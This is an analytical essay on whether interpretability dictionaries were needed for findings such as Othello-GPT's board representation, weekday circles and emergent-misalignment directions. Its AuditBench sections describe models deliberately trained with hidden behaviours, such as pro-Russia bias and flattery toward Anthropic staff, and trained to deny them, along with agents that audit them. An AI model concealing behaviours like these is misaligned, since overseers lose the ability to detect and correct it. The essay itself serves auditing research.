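Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it encloses. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data listed only the squares played, such as A4, and the model learned to continue games with legal moves. To test whether it tracked the board, the researchers trained probes to predict from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty.

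Linear probes did poorly. The best one was wrong 20.4% of the time, compared with 26.7% for a linear probe on a network with random weights. A nonlinear probe, with one extra layer, was wrong only 1.7% of the time. The researchers then edited the activations until the nonlinear probe's output matched a different board, and the model's predicted moves changed to fit the new board. They concluded that if the model represented the board, the representation "does not have a simple linear form".

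Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same model weights and the same kind of linear probe as the first paper, which Wattenberg had also worked on. They changed the labels from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours", relative to the current player, and the best linear probe was then wrong only 0.4% of the time. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a study of how to interpret probe accuracies, repeats the comparison with less training data. The table gives the error rates, using the best layer for the two older papers.

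| Probe | Labels | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues | *How High Is 0.6?* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 20.4% | 25.0% | 25.5% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 1.7% | 1.3% | 10.8% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | Not tried | 0.4% | 1.4% |

The top row shows that with the old labels, the later researchers' linear probes did no better than the original ones. This rules out the alternative explanation that the later researchers were better at training probes.

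A little algebra shows why the old labels failed. For an occupied square, let $m$ be $+1$ if the disc belongs to the current player and $-1$ if it belongs to the opponent. Let $s$ be $+1$ when the current player is black and $-1$ when the current player is white. The disc's color, with black as $+1$ and white as $-1$, is then $c = s\,m$. The average product of $m$ and $c$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[m\,c] = \mathbb{E}[s\,m^2] = \mathbb{E}[s] \approx 0$$

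because the players alternate. A probe that points along the model's own direction gets the color right on one player's turns and wrong on the other's. A nonlinear probe can multiply the two facts together, which is probably what the first team's probe had learned to do. The black-and-white linear probe still beats chance, but according to *How High Is 0.6?* one could do as well by knowing who placed a disc on each square and ignoring all the flips.

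In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda explains that the nonlinear result bothered him because he expected models to store features as directions. While patching activations between games, he found a neuron that responded to white on D1 and black on E2 on odd-numbered moves, and to the reverse on even-numbered moves. This pattern, not a dictionary, suggested the new labels. The core results took him about 20 hours.

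Li and colleagues had a linear probe, full access to the model and a strong interest in the board, but they missed a linear representation that the same kind of probe detects almost perfectly. Their probe failed because of the labels, although the result seemed to reveal something about the model. A failed probe is strong evidence against a method only if someone gave the probe the right target.

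The right target wasn't obscure, though. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program from 2017, already received board positions as the current player's pieces and the opponent's. Nanda later came across the same observation in another researcher's analysis of Go-playing networks. Before the answer was known, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted that the nonlinear probe was working from a linear representation, although his prediction didn't include the labels. Wattenberg expected a truly nonlinear representation. Even so, someone who wrote down ten other ways of describing a disc would probably have included "mine" and "yours". Li and colleagues had little reason to write such a list, because their nonlinear probe had worked.

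Nanda also had earlier work to build on, since the first paper had shown that the board state was in the activations. He found the missing description by using a few standard tools and studying one neuron. This is some evidence against the idea that unexpected hypotheses have to come from a dictionary. We don't know whether a dictionary would have led to the same labels sooner, because neither team trained one.

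### Circles of weekdays and months

For another well-known finding, the dictionary did come first. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, suspected that some concepts need several dimensions instead of a single direction. They searched for such concepts in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and in the open model Mistral 7B:

1. They compared the directions of the latents in a dictionary and grouped those that pointed in similar directions. In GPT-2 this gave 1,000 clusters.
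2. For each cluster, they rebuilt the model's activations using only that cluster's latents.
3. They applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of points varies most, and plotted the points two components at a time.

Clustering helps because the dictionary tends to learn many latents that point in different directions around a plane, and neighboring latents are similar enough to end up in one cluster. Two latents could cover the plane, but both would then have to be active at once, which the sparsity penalty discourages.

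In GPT-2, one cluster showed the days of the week in order around a circle, and others showed the months and the years of the twentieth century. The researchers spotted these circles by eye, then scored every cluster by how hard it was to break into simpler parts. Weekdays ranked 9th, years 15th and months 28th, so someone going through the plots in that order would have come across all three within the first 28. The rank of the months is less secure, because it fell to 105th when the researchers combined the scores differently.

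Researchers who know to look for the circle of weekdays can find it without a dictionary. Engels and colleagues used no dictionary for Llama 3 8B. They gave it and Mistral 7B questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and applied PCA to the activations at the name of the day. In many layers, the two leading components showed the circle. When the researchers moved the representation to another day's place on the circle, the models' answers shifted accordingly.

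Engels and colleagues believe they were the first to find circular representations of concepts that a language model uses, though several others had come close. By 2023, researchers had found circles in small networks trained only on modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. Others had found a helix in the vectors GPT-2 uses for token positions, and features that respond to numbers with the same last digit. Engels and colleagues describe all this work, none of which involved applying PCA to the names of days or months.

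Unlike in the Othello case, nobody seems to have tried the easier method and failed, and it may be that nobody tried it at all.

Judging by the Llama result, PCA would very probably have worked on the first attempt, so the only obstacle was thinking to try weekdays. Anyone who knew about the circles in modular arithmetic and wondered whether language models had them too would have started with a short list of things that repeat, such as weekdays, months, hours and compass points, and would have needed only a handful of plots.

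The dictionary search covered far more than that list, but every circle it found was for a concept that people already think of as a sequence. Engels and colleagues say it is unclear why they didn't find more interpretable multi-dimensional features. A circle for something nobody regards as cyclic would have been much better evidence that the dictionary was needed.

The dictionary did have one practical advantage. In Mistral 7B, the plane it found at layer 8 could also be used to change the model's answers at layer 6. A plane fitted directly to the layer 8 activations worked slightly better at layer 8 but had almost no effect at layer 6.

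Later work has cast doubt on part of the original finding. Engels and colleagues had noticed that "very early on Monday" moves the representation toward Sunday, and took this as a sign that the circle represents time continuously. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) started from the seven day names and averaged the activations for each, without a dictionary. In Llama 3.1 8B, stating a clock time moved a day's representation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. Steering partway toward the next day had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. "The weekday circle" therefore needs defining before asking whether a simple method would have found it. It could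 mean the arrangement, which has held up, or the continuous reading, which a simple method has now called into question.

### Two studies in June 2025

Emergent misalignment is the best example of researchers getting similar results from a dictionary and a low-compute method at nearly the same time. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, used a dictionary, while *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2025) used a difference of means between aligned and misaligned responses. Both papers found directions that make a model more or less misaligned.

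Both papers appeared in June 2025, and the preprint server's numbering puts the difference-of-means paper first. The OpenAI paper cites a web page consulted on June 11, so the team was still working on the paper that month. These dates don't show when either group made its discoveries.

The two groups' writing partly shows what they knew of each other's work. A blog version of the difference-of-means study, also called *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, doesn't mention the OpenAI work. Wang and colleagues summarize the other group's papers and call them "concurrent works", so they had read them before finishing their own. They also cite Soligo and colleagues in the passage that motivates their method, as evidence that a few directions can control broad changes in behavior. They probably added this citation late, although its placement suggests that the difference-of-means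 study helped inspire theirs. They could hardly have trained a dictionary with 2.1 million latents and steered with a thousand of them in a few days.

Neither paper reports when its team first heard about the other's work. But Soligo and colleagues published first and used a standard technique, so they seem unlikely to have derived their direction from OpenAI's dictionary. Two of them, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, belonged to the DeepMind team that had deprioritized dictionary research three months earlier, so they had good reason to try something simpler.

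Unlike most re-derivations, this success came from people who apparently didn't know the result from the dictionary. But they did know what they were trying to explain, because both groups started from the same published behavior and borrowed its discoverers' test questions. The behavior was the surprising part, as its discoverers' survey had shown. So the timing is good evidence that researchers who knew about the behavior would have found a controlling direction without a dictionary, but it has no bearing on how they would have found the behavior.

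The match between the two studies is also only partial. OpenAI's team used the texts that activate the latents to argue that the model was adopting a persona, and a difference of means comes with no such texts. But the persona idea could also have come from OpenAI's misaligned reasoning models, some of which mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning. Wang and colleagues say they made faster progress with the dictionary than with simpler approaches, but don't report how long either took.

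### What simultaneous discovery proves

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that scientific discoveries are normally made by several people independently. He thought many discoveries credited to one person would have been made by others too if they hadn't stopped looking when they heard the news. If he was right, we can't conclude much from the fact that only one group found a mechanism. For instance, after rhyme planning was reported in March 2025, nobody had a reason to keep trying to discover it independently.

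A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*, asks for discoveries that nobody else was close to making. Participants found these hard to verify. Even rivals' testimony that they weren't close is hard to rely on, because their students might have made the discovery a year later. A long period of neglect, as with Mendel's laws of heredity, is some evidence that nobody else was close. But several scientists rediscovered Mendel's laws decades later, which suggests that genetics didn't depend on him.

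The most persuasive candidate in *examples of highly counterfactual discoveries* is the shape of the Earth. A participant quotes an article saying that people worked out that the Earth is round only once, in ancient Greece, and that everyone else learned it from there. The idea was still unknown in sixteenth-century China. This is convincing because a large and learned society went many centuries without hearing the answer or finding it. Interpretability has no such isolated community. Its findings are a few years old at most, and nearly everyone in the field reads the same papers.

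When two discoveries really are independent, their timing can be strong evidence. Suppose we are unsure whether the rest of the field would find a certain mechanism about once a year or about once a decade. If discoveries arrive at random at a rate of $\lambda$ per year, the chance of another one within a month is

$$1 - e^{-\lambda/12}$$

The chance of a second discovery within a month is 8.0% at a rate of one discovery a year and 0.8% at a rate of one every ten years. A second discovery within a month therefore favors the faster rate by almost ten to one.

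Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the idea reached another group through a talk or a mutual colleague, and that the group would then have published within the month in any case. The two figures become about 17% and 11%, and their ratio drops from almost ten to 1.6, so even a fairly small chance of contact removes most of the evidence. People in this field often share drafts, so we can rarely put that chance much below 10%. The OpenAI team, for example, thanks researchers at Anthropic and one of the discoverers of emergent misalignment for feedback.

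Close publication dates can make a follow-up look like an independent discovery. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports linear representations of the Othello board in models with as few as one layer. It appeared a month after the paper by Nanda and colleagues, but it cites Nanda's earlier post, so it confirms the finding without showing that anyone else would have made it. Physics has a similar case. According to one participant in the LessWrong discussion, only Nordström and Hilbert came close to general relativity, arguably because they were following Einstein's work.

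Unpublished failures cause a different problem by hiding how often a method works. The literature contains one success whether one group tries a method and succeeds or ten groups try it and nine give up, although the success rate is 100% in the first case and 10% in the second. The difference matters a lot to a team deciding which tool to use. It matters less to a claim about the whole field, because if ten groups each have a 10% chance of success, there is a 65% chance that at least one succeeds.

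We know about the failed linear probes of the Othello model only because their failure supported the claim that the model's representation was nonlinear. A researcher who in 2023 plotted a model's representations of the days of the week at a layer where they don't form a visible circle, and then moved on, would have had nothing to publish.

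## Estimating whether the dictionary was necessary

Researchers can run the same kind of investigation many times, sometimes with a dictionary and sometimes without, and count the failures as well as the successes. They still can't observe directly whether the dictionary was necessary in any one case, because nobody can repeat a successful investigation from the start, with the same luck, but without the dictionary.

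Statisticians handle this by giving each investigation two potential outcomes. Let $Y_1$ be 1 if the investigation would succeed with the dictionary and 0 if it would fail, and let $Y_0$ be the same for the investigation without it. Counterfactual necessity is then

$$N = P(Y_0 = 0 \mid Y_1 = 1)$$

The quantity to estimate is the share of successful investigations using the dictionary that would have failed without it. This definition is incomplete until it specifies which other tools the investigator may use and sets a budget.

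### What a randomized comparison can establish

Tian and Pearl call this quantity the probability of necessity and analyze it in *Probabilities of Causation* (2000). Epidemiologists use it to estimate the probability that a patient would have stayed healthy without some exposure, and it matters in lawsuits for the same reason.

Every investigation falls into one of four groups, whose shares add up to 1:

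| | Would succeed without the dictionary | Would fail without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Would succeed with the dictionary** | $a$ | $b$ |
| **Would fail with it** | $c$ | $d$ |

Necessity is $b/(a+b)$. If researchers assign investigations to the two conditions at random, they can estimate the success rate with the dictionary, $p_1 = a+b$, and the success rate without it, $p_0 = a+c$. They can't estimate $b$ itself, but they can limit it. Since $a$ is at most $p_0$, $b = p_1 - a$ is at least $p_1 - p_0$. And since $b$ is part of both $a+b = p_1$ and $b+d = 1-p_0$, it can't exceed either of them. Dividing by $p_1$ gives

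$$\frac{\max(0,\; p_1-p_0)}{p_1} \;\le\; N \;\le\; \frac{\min(p_1,\; 1-p_0)}{p_1}$$

If investigators succeed 60% of the time with a dictionary and 40% without, the probability that an investigator who succeeded with the dictionary needed it is between 33% and 100%. Tian and Pearl show that tightening these bounds requires further assumptions.

The lower bound exceeds one half when the dictionary more than doubles the success rate. According to Tian and Pearl, courts have often used this doubling as a criterion for legal responsibility.

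The lower bound is exact if the dictionary never turns a success into a failure, so that $c = 0$. Extra tools sometimes distract people and AI agents, so this may not hold even though an investigator is free to ignore the dictionary. Each success lost in this way cancels out, in $p_1 - p_0$, one that the dictionary made possible.

*Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) shows that researchers can also narrow the bounds by measuring a characteristic of each case. Suppose the dictionary raises success from 10% to 90% for half of all hidden behaviors and lowers it from 90% to 30% for the other half. Pooled, the success rates are 60% with the dictionary and 50% without it, which gives bounds of 17% to 83%. Computing the limits on $b$ for each half and then combining them gives bounds of 67% to 83%.

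### AuditBench

*AuditBench* gives success rates of this sort. Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions or becoming much more cheerful as a conversation goes on. They instilled each behavior in two ways, with example conversations or with made-up documents about the behavior. They then trained the models not to confess, also in two ways, which gave 56 models in all.

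An AI agent investigates each model. It can always chat with the model, and in most configurations it also gets one other tool. It ends by making up to ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and the run counts as a success if another language model judges any of them correct. The agent does this 16 times for each model in each of 13 configurations, for a total of more than 11,000 runs. Since the agent tries every configuration on every model, the researchers don't need to assign models at random.

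The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool is "black-box", meaning that it only sends the model text and collects its output, without reading activations. A second language model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, runs the model on all of them and returns the results to the agent. By the formula above, at least 39% of the successes with this tool would have been failures with chat alone.

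Dictionaries brought little benefit on average. A small average gain is also a poor guide to whether a dictionary was necessary for a particular success. If a tool raised the success rate from 35.5% to 38%, anywhere from 7% to 100% of the successes with the tool could have depended on it.

With ten guesses, an agent could do fairly well by always listing the ten hidden behaviors that researchers plant most often. A useful control would be an agent that guesses without access to the model. If it succeeded 20% of the time, chat would account for much less than 35.5%.

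Some models may also have little hidden behavior to find. *AuditBench* includes smaller models based on Qwen3-14B, and *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that only 7 of the 13 screened passed a pre-registered check. A model passed if it showed its stated behavior in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original model did. Sheshadri and colleagues found in their own tests that all 56 Llama models show their behaviors well above the original model's rate, so the problem may be confined to the smaller models.

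Including models that lack the behavior being searched for widens the bounds on how often the dictionary was necessary. Suppose 40% of attempts succeed with a dictionary and 30% succeed without one. The dictionary was then necessary for between 25% and 100% of the successes achieved with it. If half the models turn out to lack the behavior, and all the successes came from the other half, the success rates among models that have the behavior are 80% and 60%. The lower bound is still 25%, but the upper bound falls to 50%.

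### When a tool finds evidence that the agent doesn't use

Sheshadri and colleagues found that several tools produced good evidence without making the agent more successful, which they call the tool-to-agent gap. They ran each tool on its own and had a language model judge whether the output pointed to the hidden behavior. Unlike the agent, which had to work out the behavior for itself, the judge knew it beforehand and so had the same advantage as a critic re-deriving a published finding.

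Often the agent didn't use the tool. For example, the agent never tried text completion, in which the model continues a piece of text outside any chat, in two thirds of the runs that offered it. The version that generates varied inputs automatically did much better, largely because it didn't rely on the agent's initiative.

Other tools misled the agent. In one configuration, it could read summaries of earlier conversations between the model and an automated tester called Petri. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used their questions to test ideas from the summaries. On one group of models, access to Petri lowered the success rate by 5 percentage points, so $c$ isn't always zero.

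Agents also misread explicit evidence. The summaries for the model that becomes more cheerful described its escalating enthusiasm, but the agents mistook it for sycophancy.

The success rates therefore depend on both the tool and the agent using it. This agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. A stronger agent might get more out of a dictionary, but it would probably also get more out of chatting, so it's hard to predict whether the dictionary would become more or less necessary.

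### One success, four alternatives

The dictionary did best on a model that expresses skepticism about AI regulation. It helped the agent find this behavior in 8 of 16 runs, so $p_1 = 0.5$. The bounds on its necessity depend on which alternative supplies $p_0$:

| Alternative to the dictionary | Successes in 16 runs | Necessity of the dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Chat alone | 1 | 0.875 to 1 |
| Chat and an activation oracle | 14 | 0 to 0.25 |
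| Chat and automated prefilling | 15 | 0 to 0.125 |
| Chat and automated text completion | 15 | 0 to 0.125 |

Prefilling means writing the opening words of the model's reply and letting the model continue. In the "automated" tools, a second language model writes the inputs.

Against chat alone, $p_0 = 1/16 = 0.0625$, and the bounds are

$$\frac{0.5-0.0625}{0.5} = 0.875 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\min(0.5,\;0.9375)}{0.5} = 1$$

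With either automated tool as the alternative, $p_0 = 15/16 = 0.9375$. The lower bound is zero because the dictionary did worse than the tool, and the upper bound is $0.0625/0.5 = 0.125$.

The model, the dictionary and the agent are the same in every row. A defender can correctly say that at least seven eighths of the dictionary's successes needed it, while a critic who has a different alternative in mind can correctly say that at most one eighth did. The claim that the dictionary was necessary is therefore incomplete unless it includes what else the investigators could have used.

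If we assume that runs succeed or fail independently, we can replace the bounds with a single number. The chance that a run without the dictionary would have failed is $1-p_0$, whether or not a run with it succeeded. This is 94% when the alternative is chat and 6% when it is either automated tool. The assumption seems reasonable for separate runs of one agent on one model. It would be wrong for a mixture of easy and hard models, because success with one tool makes it more likely that the model is easy and that the agent would also succeed with another tool.

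Which alternatives should count depends on the purpose. Someone choosing tools today should consider everything now available, but someone giving credit for a past finding should consider only what the researchers could have used then. Automated prefilling, for example, may not have occurred to anybody at the time. The activation oracle is less clear-cut because it needs no dictionary but somebody had to train it, so critics can't claim that it takes no work to set up.

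### Sampling error and selection

Sixteen runs are too few to estimate either bound precisely. The lower bound on necessity, 0.875, comes from the ratio of the two success rates, 8 to 1. An approximate 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from 1.1 to 57, so the lower bound could be anywhere from about 0.11 to 0.98. The upper bound of 0.125 against the automated tools is equally uncertain and could be as high as 0.89. One more success or failure in the smaller count would change either bound considerably.

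There is some reason to trust the low success rate for chat. In the figures that Sheshadri and colleagues posted in March 2026, chat alone never found this behavior on the same kind of model. They later corrected a fault in some of the other models and reran their experiments.

A bigger concern is that Sheshadri and colleagues chose this case from 56 models to illustrate a tool making a difference. If the dictionary had no effect, the nine successes in the 32 runs would favor it this strongly about 0.8% of the time, so we would expect less than one such case among 56 models by chance. The effect is probably real, but the most impressive of many noisy results is usually larger than the true effect. The researchers had also tuned the dictionary tool on a model of this kind. Repeating the comparison with new runs would fix the selection problem, but fixing the tuning problem would require testing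 a behavior that played no part in the tuning.

The same researchers also describe a case in which the dictionary didn't help. One model gives only positive feedback to people from Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. No tool that reads activations helped the agent find this. With a black-box tool that has the model write the user's side of a conversation, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another, because the model kept inventing users who worked at Anthropic. If a dictionary never succeeds on a behavior, its necessity there is undefined, since there are no successes to explain.

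### Behaviors that nobody planted

Dictionaries might do better or worse on behaviors that arise naturally, particularly since Szablewski and colleagues found that results on planted behaviors depend heavily on how researchers plant them. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd behavior in ordinary conversations and tested its causes by editing the prompt. For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

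Other AI agents then read the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated how likely the edit was to change the behavior. Some could also read a dictionary's latents, but this didn't help them rank edits that worked above edits that didn't. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, their scores never changed by more than 0.005 in either direction. Activation oracles and a tool that describes activations in sentences didn't help either.

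Karvonen and colleagues suggest a reason for the contrast with planted behaviors. A planted behavior tends to show up in the activations as a concept absent from the conversation, so an investigator can look for whatever seems out of place. In the natural cases, the cause was already in the prompt, such as a parameter's name. The tools' output usually included both the cause and the behavior, but almost never the connection between them.

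A finding of no average benefit puts the lower bound on necessity at zero, but the true value may be higher. Karvonen and colleagues found that the tools gave the agent useful information in some cases and misled it in others. If agents were right 70% of the time both with and without a dictionary, up to 43% of their correct answers with it could still have depended on it, provided that it also made them lose an equal number of correct answers. The experiment also tested only whether agents could judge a proposed cause, not whether they could come up with one, which is where defenders expect dictionaries to help most.

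### Finding something sooner

A dictionary can be unnecessary in the long run and still save a lot of time. Suppose a team would find each of twelve mechanisms in month three with a dictionary and in month nine without one. The dictionary is necessary for all twelve if the team has six months to work, and for none if the team has a year. In both cases, the dictionary speeds up the work by six months.

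Epidemiologists distinguish between "excess" and "etiologic" cases of a disease. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* defines an excess case as a patient who would not have fallen ill by the end of the study without the exposure. An etiologic case is anyone for whom the exposure was a cause, including people who would have fallen ill later anyway. According to *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, courts generally count both, and people often confuse the excess share with the probability that the exposure was a cause. It is a similar mistake to conclude that a dictionary contributed nothing because a probe would eventually have found the same mechanism.

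The anti-regulation model shows how the budget matters. With chat alone, one run in 16 succeeded, so an agent would need 16 runs on average to find the behavior, compared with two runs using the dictionary. The chance that at least one of $k$ independent chat runs succeeds is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{15}{16}\right)^k$$

Eleven chat runs have a 51% chance of at least one success, about the same as one run with the dictionary, and forty have a 92% chance. Forty runs with the dictionary would almost certainly produce at least one success, so the dictionary's necessity against chat falls from at least 87.5% with a budget of one run to about 8% with a budget of forty.

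However, forty runs produce up to 400 guesses, and somebody has to recognize the right one. In the benchmark this takes no effort, because a judge already knows the answer. In a real investigation, recognizing the right guess could easily take longer than the runs. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* gives some idea of what is possible without such a judge. When AI agents played the auditing game that Anthropic had first given to human teams, a single agent won 13% of the time. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised this to 42%.

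Whether necessity or speed matters more depends on the deadline. A company with two weeks to check a model before release needs to know what it would miss in two weeks. For the field as a whole, the delay is more informative. Researchers could report it as months saved, much as risk assessors count the healthy years of life lost to an exposure. *The methodology of quantitative risk assessment studies* lists that measure alongside the two kinds of case. For the misalignment directions that two groups published in the same month, the dictionary probably saved little time.

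### What each success costs

Necessity also ignores cost. If each run costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, and $n$ successes share a training cost of $T$, then

$$\text{cost per success} = \frac{c}{p} + \frac{T}{n}$$

If every run costs $2, the success rates for the anti-regulation model imply that a success costs $32 with chat, about $2.13 with automated text completion, and $4 plus a share of the training cost with the dictionary. A dictionary that cost $28,000 to train would need to produce 1,000 successes to match chat on cost. Even for someone who downloaded it for free, the dictionary would be cheaper than text completion only if a run with text completion cost nearly twice as much as a run with the dictionary.

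Sheshadri and colleagues used a dictionary that another company had already trained and released, so $T$ was zero for them, though not for the field. The dictionary's raw output was too long and noisy for the agent, so they still had to make the tool usable, and the estimate should include that work too.

### Tools that work together

Comparisons that add one tool at a time can also fail to show how tools combine. Suppose chat alone succeeds 10% of the time, adding either a dictionary or text completion raises this to 50%, and adding both raises it to 55%. The dictionary's necessity is at least 80% for an investigator with only chat, but the lower bound falls to 9% for one who already has text completion. The lower bound for text completion is also 9% for someone who already has the dictionary. Each tool seems dispensable when the other is available, but removing both lowers the success rate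 from 55% to 10%.

Two tools can also be much more useful together than either is alone. If either tool alone raised success only to 15%, but the two together raised it to 60%, comparing single tools would make both look nearly useless. But the dictionary's necessity for someone who already had text completion would be at least 75%. This is plausible when one tool is good at suggesting ideas and the other is good at testing them. In the rhyme study, the attribution graph pointed to the newline, and ordinary interventions then showed that the newline mattered.

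Researchers can test whether a dictionary and another tool work better together by comparing four groups, one with neither tool, one with only the dictionary, one with only the other tool, and one with both. *AuditBench* gave the agent one extra tool at a time, so it can't show whether a dictionary and an automated black-box tool would do better together. Anthropic's earlier agents had several tools at once, and Anthropic reports that interpretability tools and semantic search of the training data were both key to winning the auditing game. The tools may have helped each other, or each may have provided a separate route to the answer.

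### Counting what neither method found

So far we have considered single investigations with a known target. We can also ask how many mechanisms a model contains and how many each method misses. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Software engineers have used this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many defects remain after several inspectors have read a document. As *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) explains, if most defects have been noticed by only one inspector each, there are probably many more that nobody noticed.

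Suppose that one team searches a model with a dictionary and finds 40 mechanisms, another team searches the same model with cheap methods and finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The dictionary team found 12 of the other team's 30, or 40%. If those 30 are a fair sample of everything there is to find, the dictionary team also found 40% of the total, so the total is

$$\hat{M} = \frac{40 \times 30}{12} = 100$$

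The two teams found $40 + 30 - 12 = 58$ different mechanisms, which leaves 42 that neither found. Chapman's correction, commonly used for small counts, gives a total of about 97.

The lists also help estimate whether the dictionary was necessary. The other team's cheap methods missed 28 of the dictionary's 40 mechanisms, or 70%, and the dictionary missed 18 of the other team's 30, or 60%. We know whether each team found each mechanism, so we don't need the bounds. However, the 70% applies only to these two teams and their budgets, and another team using the same methods might have found a different 30.

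The estimate of 100 assumes that the two searches are independent, meaning that a mechanism found by one is no more or less likely to be found by the other. They almost certainly aren't, because some mechanisms are easy to find by any method, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too small. There could be another 900 mechanisms that neither method can detect, and the three counts would be the same. If the methods instead specialize in different kinds of mechanism, the overlap is too small and the estimate is too large.

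Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, uses capture-recapture to estimate how many actions are missing from AI agents' logs, and stresses that the data can't show whether the independence assumption holds. In simulations where the chance of losing a record depended on the type of action, a nominal 95% interval contained the true count as little as 19% of the time, and the output showed no sign of the problem.

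Re-derivation is an especially damaging form of dependence. If critics pick their targets from the dictionary's published findings, everything they find is on both lists. Thirty re-derivations of 40 findings would give $40 \times 30/30 = 40$, which would suggest that the dictionary had found everything. Even a few re-derivations matter. If 10 of the 12 shared mechanisms were re-derivations, removing them would leave 20 findings from the simpler methods, 2 of them shared, and raise the estimate from 100 to 400. That is probably too high, since the simpler methods might have found some of those 10 anyway, but with so few shared findings, nobody could say by how much.

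The lists also need accurate matching. If a judge fails to notice that four findings on the two lists describe the same mechanism in different words, the overlap drops from 12 to 8 and the estimate rises to 150. Theodoro found this a serious problem even for computer logs. In one test environment, the interval contained the true count 95% of the time when records had exact identifiers, but only 40% of the time when the program matched them by what they described. Mechanisms have no identifiers, so they have to be matched by description. False findings also distort the estimate. If 3 of the 30 findings on the other list were mistakes, and none of those 3 were on the dictionary's list, the estimate should have been 90.

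Capture-recapture is therefore more useful for warning that a search may be incomplete than for estimating how much there is to find. Little overlap between two blinded teams' findings is good reason to think that a lot remains to be found, but a large overlap could mean either that the teams found nearly everything or that they share the same blind spots.

### When nobody has run the comparison

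Most published findings come with no randomized comparison and no second blinded team, only a record of which researchers used dictionaries and what they found. Tian and Pearl prove that, given such records alone, the probability that the dictionary was necessary could be anywhere from 0 to 1. Researchers choose dictionaries for problems where they expect them to work, so we can't infer from their success rate how they would have done with another method.

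Researchers can still give a reasoned estimate if they split the problem in two. Let $g$ be the chance that somebody would have proposed the mechanism without the dictionary, within a stated budget, and let $h$ be the chance that the available methods would then have confirmed it. The necessity of the dictionary for that finding is roughly

$$N \approx 1 - g\,h$$

A re-derivation is good evidence about $h$ but almost none about $g$. Suppose $g$ is 60% and $h$ is 90%, making necessity 46%. A re-derivation that raised $h$ to 100% would lower necessity only to 40%. If we learned instead that $g$ was 90%, with $h$ still at 90%, necessity would fall to 19%.

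Karvonen and colleagues made a quick estimate of $g$. They took four findings credited to a tool that describes activations in sentences, described each behavior without its cause, and asked two Claude models for their five best explanations, sampling each model ten times per behavior. For every finding and both models, the published cause was among the first three explanations in at least 60% of samples. For rhyme planning, one of the four findings, the older Opus 4.1 listed the published cause first in 2 of 10 samples and among its first three in 8. The newer Opus 4.5 listed it first in 7 and among its first three in all 10.

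Researchers could do the same for dictionary findings in an afternoon, but the rhyme result shows how it can mislead. Karvonen and colleagues chose models trained before the paper about the tool came out. In the rhyme test, both models were released after the Haiku study of March 2025 made rhyme planning public, so the newer model's better score may partly reflect training data that included the finding. The people who wrote the descriptions also knew the causes. A fairer version would use models trained before anyone published the finding, and descriptions by someone who hasn't heard of it.

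Karvonen and colleagues expect that a leading model can usually find an approximate explanation for an unexpected behavior within 10 to 100 guesses. If they are right, the search would often cost less than $10, since their own agent ran roughly 10 to 15 experiments per investigation for about $1, not counting the cost of running the model under study. But they were testing which feature of a prompt causes a behavior, which anyone can check by editing the prompt. Testing 100 guesses about the internal steps by which a model adds or rhymes would take a researcher far longer.

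A useful report would list the alternatives, the budget and the failed attempts, identify who estimated $g$ and whether they already knew the answer, and give a range. For rhyme planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the alternative might be a month of patching by researchers with full access to the model. Someone might put $g$ between 50% and 90%, because people had already discussed planning in poems, and $h$ between 80% and 95%, because patching worked in Gemma-3-27B. The probability that the dictionary was necessary would then be between about 15% and 60%. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about $g$, so successfully re-deriving the mechanism in another open model would barely narrow it.
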